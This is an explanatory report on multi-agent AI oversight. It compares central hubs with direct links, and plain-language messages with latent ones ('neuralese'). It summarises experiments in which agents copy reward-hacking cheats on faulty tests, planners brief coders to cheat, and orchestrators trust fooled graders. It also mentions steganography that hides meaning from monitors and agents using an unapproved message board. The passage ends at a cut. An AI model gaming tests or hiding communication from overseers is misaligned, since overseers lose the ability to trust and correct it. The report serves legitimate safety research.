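# Restricting how AI agents communicate: central routing and plain-language messages as safety measures

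## Channels, network shapes and message languages

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task and send one another messages. Its builders decide who may message whom and what a message may consist of. Two possible safety measures are to route every message through a central hub and to allow only messages in ordinary human language. Both are meant to let people, and the monitoring software they run, follow what the group is doing. If agents instead message one another directly or exchange numbers that the models compute internally, the system can be faster and more capable, but it is harder to inspect.

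### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent as an underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of external tools. Several agents can run on the same model and still behave differently because their roles and memories differ. A message is anything one agent sends that another receives as input. A channel is a route that messages can take from one agent to another. It has a direction, so a worker may be able to report to a supervisor without receiving anything back.

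Researchers describe a group of communicating agents as a graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of agents and *E* is the set of permitted channels. Each channel is an ordered pair (*u*, *v*), in which agent *v* receives what agent *u* sends. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this description to study how private data leaks through a group. In each round, every agent writes a new response based on its own last response, its memory and the last responses of the agents that have a channel to it. Information therefore travels one channel per round. The pattern of channels, called the group's topology, determines which agents can learn a given fact and how early.

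The table below shows four common network shapes. A link is a pair of agents that can message each other. The last column gives the smallest number of agents whose sent and received messages together include all the group's traffic.

| Topology | Links among five agents, A to E | Links among *n* agents | Links among 256 agents | Agents to watch, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E | *n* − 1 | 255 | 1 |
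| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | *n* − 1 | 255 | 128 |
| Tree | A–B, A–C, B–D, B–E | *n* − 1 | 255 | 15, if one manager has 15 team leads with 16 workers each |
| Mesh | all ten pairs | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 32,640 | 255 |

In the star, A is the hub and the other agents are leaves. The mesh of 256 agents has 128 times as many links as the star, and the gap widens with size. Doubling the group to 512 agents adds 256 links to the star and 98,176 to the mesh. But the number of links does not reliably show how hard the overseer's task is. A chain has as many links as a star, yet each agent in it sees only a small part of the traffic, and an overseer would have to watch every second agent to see every message.

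A star reduces the number of places to watch but not the amount to read. If the hub forwards everything, any leaf can still reach any other, and each message between leaves uses two links instead of one. Messages can also bypass a hub if the leaves have links to each other. Liu and colleagues also tested a "star-ring", in which each leaf is linked to the hub and to its neighbours in a circle. With 256 agents, half of the star-ring's 510 links don't involve the hub.

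The hub can be an ordinary program or an agent. A server that relays and logs all the messages is a hub, even if the network looks like a mesh to the agents. A hub is an orchestrator when it is an agent that also divides and assigns the work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the Claude model can delegate tasks and collect the results, or a script can contain the plan.

### What a message is made of

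A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers in the light of the tokens that came before, and the list that results is a hidden state. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard formula for the last step:

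p(next token | text so far) = softmax(*h* *W*)

Here *h* is the final layer's hidden state, *W* is a matrix that turns *h* into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The KV cache saves repeated work in this loop. For every token, each layer computes a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later tokens, and a value, which holds the content they draw on. These keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the cache. Zou and colleagues describe the cache as the model's working memory.

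*KVMARK* (2026) explains that an agent receiving text splits it into tokens again and processes them from its own first layer, without any of the sender's internal representations. If both agents run on the same model architecture, the sender can pass its KV cache instead, and the receiver continues as if it had done the earlier computation itself. Passing caches, hidden states or embeddings between agents in place of text is called latent communication.

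A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 at log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, consists of 1,024 numbers, which at 16 bits each comes to 16,384 bits, nearly a thousand times as much. These figures measure capacity, and the amount of information useful to the receiver may be far smaller. Still, converting a hidden state into a token certainly loses some information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that a model loses some when it compresses its hidden state into probabilities over tokens, and more when it draws just one of them.

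Having to fit information into tokens also makes it possible to oversee models by reading what they write. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this argument about the chain of thought, the text that a model writes to itself while reasoning. Everything the model carries forward through that text has to fit into tokens, which people can read far more easily than they can interpret thousands of numbers in which many features overlap. The argument also applies to text that one agent writes to another.

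### How readable a message is

Ordinary prose is the easiest kind of message to follow. If an agent writes that a server failed its disk check and the release should wait, anyone who knows English can understand the message, whether or not it is true.

Liu and colleagues made their agents answer in fixed-format fields, one of which held a short summary of whatever the agent chose to remember. Software can check a field more easily than a paragraph, but a person needs to know what the entries stand for. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives an example from a simulated town, where agents had taken to writing "clean null" for a claim that someone had properly tested and that showed no effect. One of them then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. Both words are English, but a reader cannot understand the code without knowing what the tool counted as a proper test.

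Shorthand is harder to read because it uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways. The *Roadmap* cites evaluations of o3, an OpenAI model, whose chain of thought used unusual terms in non-standard ways, to the point of forming a dialect. Invented codes are harder still. Their characters are recognisable and may form word-like strings, but without the key they are like an unknown language to the reader. Numerical states are the hardest. A KV cache contains no characters, so the reader depends on tools that interpret or translate it.

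This ranking describes how a message looks, which can be misleading. In steganography, an agent hides a second meaning in text that reads normally, for instance through its choice of synonyms. The *Roadmap* also considers what it calls alien reasoning, in which a model uses familiar words for concepts that people do not have. Reading it would be like a layperson trying to follow a proof in abstract mathematics.

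A plain-language restriction clearly allows prose and excludes caches and ciphers. It also allows fields, as long as somebody documents them. Shorthand is harder to judge because an agent can drift into it one abbreviation at a time, and no single message marks the point where it broke the rule.

### Two separate restrictions

Developers can require central routing, plain-language messages, both or neither, and working systems exist for all four combinations. For example, two Anthropic systems use text but connect their agents differently. In the Research system, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates to specialised subagents that run in parallel, while teammates in Claude Code's agent teams message each other directly.

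Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, a method for agents to exchange latent messages, and ran it in two layouts. In the hierarchical layout, agents that specialise in code, mathematics and science each work on a question and pass their results to a summarizer. In the sequential layout, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, each handing its cache to the next. Only the last agent writes text. Zou and colleagues note that their method does not depend on how the agents are organised, which is good evidence that network shape and message language are separate engineering choices.

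| | Text messages | Latent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Anthropic's Research system: a lead agent delegates to subagents | LatentMAS, hierarchical layout: specialists pass caches to a summarizer |
| Peer-to-peer | Agent teams in Claude Code: teammates message one another | LatentMAS, sequential layout: each agent passes its cache to the next |

The sequential layout counts as peer-to-peer because no hub stands between one agent and the next, although a chain is much sparser than a mesh. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar chain of four agents in which each adds its own cache to the one it received, so the unreadable part of the record grows with every step. Real products can also fit more than one row. Subagents in Claude Code normally return their results to the agent that called them, but Anthropic's documentation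 says that subagents that Claude has named can also message each other. This is the star-ring problem again, because a hub exists but some messages bypass it.

A hub is meant to record every message and allow one to be stopped before it arrives. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for controls outside the model that enforce each agent's limits, monitor consequential activity and preserve records that others can verify independently. A hub is one natural place for such controls. Its record is complete only if the agents have no other way to communicate, and they may find one. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had approved. Blocking messages is harder than recording them because the hub has to recognise a harmful message in time. If the hub is itself an agent, the overseer is also trusting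 a system of the same kind as those being supervised.

A plain-language rule is meant to produce a readable record, on the assumption that the words mean roughly the same thing to the agents as to the reader. It does not require every message to be candid. The *Roadmap* sets a weaker condition for chains of thought. A model may leave things out or add irrelevant reasoning, as long as it cannot reason about a dangerous act without the monitor catching it. The equivalent condition for messages would be that agents cannot coordinate on something harmful without leaving signs of it in the text.

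Central routing and plain-language messages each give an overseer only part of what they provide together. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports on a system in which specialists sent a coordinator an average of 279 megabytes of cache. A hub could log all of it, but the log would consist of numbers that a person couldn't read. In a mesh of agents that write clear English, an overseer can read each message but has to collect them from thousands of links.

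### The word "neuralese"

Public discussion of latent communication often uses the word "neuralese", whose meaning has shifted. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed it for the lists of numbers that small neural networks learned to send each other while playing cooperative games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. An observer cannot tell from the numbers whether the cars are reporting their exact coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter and leave.

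Andreas and colleagues tried to translate the messages. They had no examples of the same message in both languages, so they matched a list of numbers with an English phrase when both would lead a listener to similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. For idealised games with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a listener who relies on such a translation loses at most √(2*D*) of the expected reward, where *D* is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the two beliefs. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

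*AI 2027* uses "neuralese" differently, for a single model's reasoning. In the scenario, a model feeds its hidden states back into its own early layers, which lets it think for longer without writing anything down. Its long-term memory is also a bundle of vectors, and groups of agents share some of these memory banks, so agents can communicate through vectors too. The *Roadmap* likewise reserves "neuralese" for numbers that a model feeds back to itself, and treats drifting language and steganography separately as "encoded reasoning".

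Microsoft's use of "neuralese" in December 2026 is much broader. According to Baronchelli, it covers any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. Under that definition, a message in coded English and a KV cache are both neuralese, although a glossary might make the message readable and would not help with the cache. Because the term is so broad, claims about how widespread neuralese is are hard to assess. In *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, Scribner (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents are already talking to each other this way. Scribner notes that Smith did not specify which agents or how widespread the practice is. Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids the company's own models to use neuralese for reasoning or for communicating with other AI systems.

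## How central routing works and what it costs

### One message's path through a hub

Suppose an agent that tests software finds that a server has failed its disk check. To ask the agent in charge of the release to wait, it sends the hub a message and the recipient's name.

The hub must first identify who sent the message. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a commercial hub in which every agent has a cryptographic identity. The gateway verifies that identity, looks up the recipient in a registry of approved agents and tools, and checks whether the sender may contact it. By default, it allows only traffic that an administrator has explicitly authorised. It also logs the interaction. Administrators can add a content filter to detect leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. If the message passes, the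 gateway delivers it, and the release agent's reply can go through the same checks.

The protection depends heavily on the settings. Google's gateway can run its permission check in an audit-only mode, which records violations but does not prevent them. Its access rules can refer to the details of a request only when the request uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. For messages between agents, the rules cover who may talk to whom, and the optional filter checks the content.

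Two organisations may not want to share a hub. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement modelled on email, in which each organisation runs its own server. The sender's server authenticates the agent, signs the whole message and finds the recipient's server through the internet's address directory. The recipient's server verifies the signature, stores the message in an inbox and only then confirms receipt. The sender's server keeps the message and retries until that confirmation arrives. The receiving agent collects the message when it is next online.

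The signature stays with the stored message, so an investigator can later check which organisation sent it and whether anyone altered it. The signature doesn't prove which agent wrote the message. The operators of the two servers hold the signing keys and can read the inboxes, so an overseer has to trust them as well.

### What a program can stop and what an orchestrator can stop

A hub that is an ordinary program applies fixed rules. It can block messages that come from an unregistered sender, pass between a forbidden pair of agents, use the wrong format or contain a known attack phrase. It can also limit how many messages an agent sends, a feature that the Agentic AI Foundation lists for an open-source gateway. Such limits help even when no agent intends harm. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents sharing a job queue with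 limited capacity flooded it by running programs that checked it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

But a program with fixed rules cannot tell whether the disk check really failed. An orchestrator can ask for the test output, compare it with another agent's report and notice when a proposed step is unrelated to the task. It can also withhold a message, rewrite it or give the work to a different agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common variant in which a separate critic agent reviews the workers' output before the orchestrator accepts it.

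*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that an orchestrator makes oversight manageable because it concentrates responsibility in one place, while peer-to-peer groups are harder to audit. This is a judgement about system design, and the paper does not measure how much misconduct an orchestrator catches. An orchestrator can misread a report, accept a false one or leave out important information.

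The two kinds of hub can work together. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends a design in which ordinary code controls the order of steps and calls a language model only where a step needs one. In a version designed for safety, the code would carry and record every message, and the orchestrator would decide how to act on it. The orchestrator's mistakes could then affect the work but not remove anything from the log.

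### How a hub affects performance

The most detailed measurements come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT that they have since enlarged. They compared five arrangements:

- A single agent did the whole task.
- In an independent group, agents worked without contact and an aggregator joined their outputs without checking them.
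- In a centralised group, an orchestrator divided the task and reviewed the results.
- In a decentralised group, every agent could message every other, and they debated until they reached a consensus.
- A hybrid group had an orchestrator and some direct links between workers.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested them on six sets of tasks, except for one model that was unavailable for two of the sets, for a total of 260 configurations. All the arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so the agents in a group had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

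The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the task sets, and each group's change relative to it.

| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
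| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

On the sixth set, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, independent groups gained 1.7% and centralised groups lost 19.2%.

Groups of agents did well where the work divided naturally. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft tasks, by contrast, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

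For a developer choosing between a hub and a mesh, the relevant comparison is between centralised and decentralised groups. The hub scored 2.2 percentage points higher on financial research and 1.2 higher on bug fixing, but 4.3 points lower on office tasks, 2.8 lower on web search and 5.0 lower on planning. Kim and colleagues reported overall averages of 46.3% for centralised groups and 47.7% for decentralised ones. Central routing therefore reduced performance only slightly overall in these tests, and far less than using a group for an unsuitable task did. The bug-fixing result is weak evidence because each configuration attempted only 20 problems, which leaves a typical margin of error of about 20 points either way.

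The extra work was also similar, with centralised groups taking about 6% more turns than decentralised ones. In the study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent group 11.4 (58% more), a decentralised group 26.1 (263% more), a centralised group 27.7 (285% more) and a hybrid group 44.3 (515% more). Most groups had only three or four agents, though, and the comparison might be different with hundreds, because a decentralised group would have far more links and the central agent would have far more to read.

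The study's most robust finding was that once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others brought diminishing and often negative returns. Models are now much better than those in the study, so more tasks probably fall in this range. Developers should consider using one capable agent before choosing a network shape, because a single agent leaves no messages between agents to supervise.

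Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web-search tasks. In centralised groups, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This suggests that a developer could use a weaker but better-understood model as the hub, though with some loss of performance. In another set of mixed groups, centralised ones scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model.

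### What the error factors measure

Later work often quotes two other figures from the study, an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralised groups. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The current version makes clearer that the factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures create. The factor is 7.8 for decentralised groups and 5.1 for hybrids.

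A separate measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is about 1.1 to 1.3, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent groups fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. Even on PlanCraft, where independent groups had their worst result, they failed 83.0% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a single agent, or 1.9 times as often. The log-based factor on its own also did not predict how well a group performed once Kim and colleagues had allowed for the groups' other properties (*p* = 0.66).

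There is more direct evidence that checking helps. Groups whose members could check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent groups made 4.6% more. The 22.7% average includes decentralised groups, so the benefit may come from the checking rather than the hub. Centralised groups did keep better track of information. Their agents failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised groups and 24.1% in independent ones.

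### How many errors a hub could catch

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, offers a simple model of how a checking hub reduces failures. Each of *n* agents does one subtask and makes an error with probability *p*, and the whole task fails if any error reaches the final result. Without checking, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A hub that catches each error with probability *d* lets an error through with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the probability of failure becomes

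1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Banu divides these by *p*, the failure rate of one agent on one subtask, to get an amplification factor. This factor is at most *n* without a hub and at most *n*(1 − *d*) with one.

If a task has five subtasks, each with a 5% error rate, and no one checks the results, the task fails 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of the time. If the hub catches 75% of errors, each subtask has a 1.25% chance of an uncaught error, and the task fails 1 − 0.9875⁵ = 6.1% of the time. The amplification factors are 4.5 and 1.2, just under the limits of 5 and 1.25. A single agent doing all five subtasks with the same error rate and no checking would also fail 22.6% of the time, so the calculation shows the value of checking but isn't evidence against using several agents.

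The model assumes that errors in different subtasks are independent and that the hub is equally good at catching all of them. The hub's detection rate is the weaker assumption, because a hub that runs on the same model as the workers may share their blind spots. Banu treats this case separately for a worker and a verifier. If the verifier misses errors with probability *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the worker erring and the verifier being unable to see it, an error gets through with probability

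*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

This can be applied to each of the five subtasks with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.25, still treating the subtasks as independent of one another:

| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that the whole task fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% |
| 0.4 (approximately the maximum) | 22.6% |

A correlation of 0.2 between the hub's errors and the workers' errors removes about half of the hub's benefit. At the maximum correlation, the hub misses every error the workers make and so provides no benefit.

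Workers' errors can also be correlated. If all five always err together, an unchecked group fails only 5% of the time, but when it does, every part of the result is wrong. The workers' answers also agree with each other, so a hub that looks for contradictions finds none.

There is good reason to expect such correlations. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Banu recommends checks that fail in different ways from the workers, such as running the code or using another family of models, but notes that their benefit has to be measured in each case.

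Banu compares his model with Kim and colleagues' factors, which he describes as ratios of failure rates. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is about 3.9, which in his model would correspond to a hub that catches roughly 74% of errors, though he warns against reading the figures so literally. The current version of Kim and colleagues' study defines the factors as extra work, so they provide no estimate of the detection rate.

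### Delay, lost information and limited context

A program adds little delay. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, passing a message through two servers added about 2.7 milliseconds to the median delivery time compared with a direct connection. All the software ran on one machine, so a real network would add travel time. A program can still be a single point of failure, because messages stop or wait if the server goes down. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists this risk and limited scalability as the main drawbacks of central orchestration.

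An orchestrator is much slower because it has to run a model on every message it considers. If it needs ten seconds for each report, it can handle 360 an hour. A hundred workers that each report every ten minutes would send 600 an hour, so the queue would keep growing.

Developers have to decide what agents do while they wait. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator helps one agent at a time, and only an urgent request can interrupt it. An agent with a medium-priority request continues on a default path until the orchestrator is free. This keeps the work moving, but if the agent was asking permission to do something risky, it has gone ahead without the check.

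Information also gets lost as it passes between agents. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) traces how this can happen to a single finding. Software may cut the finding from a tool's output to fit a size limit before the worker reads it, or the worker may drop it from its own history. If the worker never hands the finding over, it is missing from the final answer. Banu proves more generally that a summary can never contain more information about a result than the sender had, and that it contains less whenever the handoff omits something relevant. When an orchestrator summarises a worker's summary for the next worker, information can be lost at both steps.

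Orchestrators also make mistakes when they brief workers. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) found that models writing instructions for other agents left out background that a role needed, or swapped the files that two roles were responsible for. In *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), models planned how to divide tasks of up to 1,000 parts among as many as 100 agents and how much of each result to pass on, and a simulator scored the plans. Preserving important information mattered more than adding agents. The simulator's scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, but this figure comes from six models and falls to 0.42 without one of them.

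The orchestrator's memory is also limited. A language model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, and a busy orchestrator eventually fills it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that handles this by summarising older exchanges when the orchestrator's context is nearly full, while keeping the current task list and the status of running agents. The recorded results of finished agents remain retrievable. An overseer needs the original messages to remain retrievable too, because a log containing only the orchestrator's summaries would lack anything the orchestrator left out.

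An orchestrator's performance can fall long before its context window is full. Patel put every agent's details into the orchestrator's context at once and measured how often it gave the right guidance. Accuracy was 60% with three agents and 21% with ten. The ten-agent prompt used only about 2,900 of the 204,800 tokens the model could take, so the orchestrator was confusing the agents with one another rather than running out of room. Patel's alternative gives the orchestrator full details of the agent that needs help and a status note of at most 200 tokens on each of the others. With this method, accuracy was at least 90% in all eight scripted scenarios. The gain was smaller, at 17 to 20 percentage points, when agents wrote their own questions.

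An orchestrator that sees one agent in full and the rest as short notes gives better guidance, but it is less likely to notice when two agents' messages are worrying in combination. Catching such combinations is one of the reasons for having a hub. A separate monitor that reads the complete log could catch them without having to direct the work.

### Swarms that share a forum

Anthropic compared cooperating agents with independent ones on the task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The 45 cooperating agents each had their own virtual machine and the same instructions. They coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

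With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But roughly half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the independent agents found nine that the swarm missed.

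The agents posted to a single forum where an overseer could read everything, and the arbiter acted as a final gate. This setup resembles a hub that is a program. The swarm's agents still specialised and built their own tools, which suggests that agents can cooperate usefully when their messages are kept in one place. However, the experiment did not compare a hub with a mesh, and the task was easy to share because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another's work.

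Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where the parts depend on each other. Some swarms received only a general instruction to cooperate, some had prescribed teams, and some were told to take assignments from one agent designated as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The experiment does not show how an enforced hub would perform, because agents in the swarms with a chief executive could still use the forum. It does show that telling agents to follow an orchestrator is a poor substitute for designing the network so that their messages must go through one.

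A third experiment suggests what a hub could gain by collecting information. Groups of four agents chose between two options after a discussion. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. A hub that received every fact would be in the same position as that agent, but it would depend on workers to report the facts that did not fit the apparent consensus.

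### Direct links under central control

A developer can also control centrally which agents may talk to each other but let their messages travel directly. In *MAGIQ* (2026), an agent asks a central provider for permission to contact a named peer. If the agent's policy allows it, the provider supplies the peer's network details and a signed authorisation. The two agents then open a direct session, and the receiving agent sets limits on time and the number of messages. The policy also caps how many sessions the pair may have.

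If agents message each other directly once the provider has approved the connection, messages no longer pass through the hub, which removes most of the delay and the risk of a queue. The provider can still refuse a connection and knows which agents asked to connect, but it does not see what they write. The software that runs each agent could restore the record by sending a copy of every message to a central log. The copying would have to be outside the agent's control, and an overseer would usually read a copy too late to stop the message.

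Direct links between agents do not necessarily improve performance. In Kim and colleagues' study, workers in hybrid groups had to follow an orchestrator and negotiate with each other at the same time. These groups took 60% more turns than centralised ones and had no significant advantage in success rate. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8% in centralised groups and 3.2% in decentralised ones. A few direct links with a narrow purpose, such as passing a large file, might avoid these problems, but the study did not test them.

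## How cheating, misuse and leaks depend on the network's shape

In experiments, a hub has made groups of agents safer in some settings and more dangerous in others, depending largely on what the hub passed on and how much of the task each agent could see. The experiments covered cheating that spreads between agents, harmful requests from users and leaks of private data.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

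Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied how it spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could submit correct code that failed, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

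Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a shared file of each other's earlier submissions, which the system labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the file was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

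Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. In the teams, 94% of agents cheated after an accepted cheat appeared in the file, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. When Vaid planted a single accepted cheat to test the effect directly, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

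Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see the cheat, nearly always with a rejection label, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated. A hub that detects a cheat but forwards it with a warning label still shows other agents how to do it. Withholding the cheat might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

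Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A hub could therefore delay acceptance until other agents have had time to object. Placement also mattered, since a note above an honest agent's code in the shared file made almost no difference.

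Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12% when they posted them.

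These figures include cheating that was not copied from the planted cheater. In the first round, 11% of the 191 unplanted agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents must have cheated for another reason. One reason may have been seeing honest teammates fail. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater. The experiments with planted cheats in small teams are better evidence that exposure to cheating causes agents to cheat.

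The networks were either clustered or random. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, so a cheat copied at every opportunity could reach at most 6 agents after one round, 18 after two and 36 after three. In the random networks, the limits were 6, 36 and 186. Cheating was somewhat more common in the random networks (34% compared with 26%), but there were too few networks to be confident of the difference. Vaid did not test a star network, in which all messages pass through a central hub. If the hub forwarded everything, a cheat could reach all 255 other agents in two steps, so central routing would limit the spread only if the hub held some messages back.

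### When a cheat grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a formula for the early stage of this process. Suppose that a small share *x* of the passing solutions in a common pool are cheats, and that each agent reads *k* solutions drawn at random. The chance that one of them is a cheat is roughly *kx*. Let *θ* be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among the *k*, and *u* the probability that it passes after seeing none. Each attempt then produces about *kxθ* new cheats and *u* other passing solutions. The share of cheats in the next pool is approximately *Rx*, where

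*R* = *kθ*/*u*

The share of cheats grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1, as honest solutions dilute the cheats. For example, with *k* = 5 and *θ* = 4%, *R* is 0.4 when agents pass half of their tasks without cheating, and the cheats die out. When agents pass only a tenth of their tasks without cheating, *R* is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at each step.

The formula represents the network's shape by *k*, the number of other agents' solutions each agent reads. Showing agents fewer solutions should slow the spread of a cheat, although *θ* may also change, since one cheat is easier to overlook among ten solutions than among three. Task difficulty matters just as much. In Vaid's experiments no correct solution could pass, so *u* was close to zero, which created ideal conditions for cheating to spread. The formula also assumes that all agents draw from the same pool of solutions,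 so it fits a shared library better than a network in which agents read only their neighbours' solutions.

Hu and colleagues tested how cheating spreads using small open models that had learned to fool a grader during training. They showed these models' code to other agents as examples for new tasks. With five examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could revise failed code using the grader's error messages, doing so in 14.5% of those cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

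They also found two ways an orchestrator can make matters worse. In one test, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coding agents based on their past work and pass records. Several of the orchestrator models chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same agent. These models did not cheat, but they trusted scores from a grader that the agent had fooled.

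In the other test, a model that had learned to cheat wrote plans for honest coding agents, much as an orchestrator briefs its workers. When the planner and coder could both revise their work after feedback, Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 40.9% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. With an honest planner, no model cheated on more than 1% of problems. The plans were in ordinary language, so a plain-language rule would not have blocked them, but a reader could have caught any that openly proposed cheating.

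A separate agent that checked the code before release stopped most cheats, but it also rejected some genuine solutions. Most checkers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the grader, so a hub's checker should probably judge the work without seeing the grader's result.

### An exploit in a mathematics swarm

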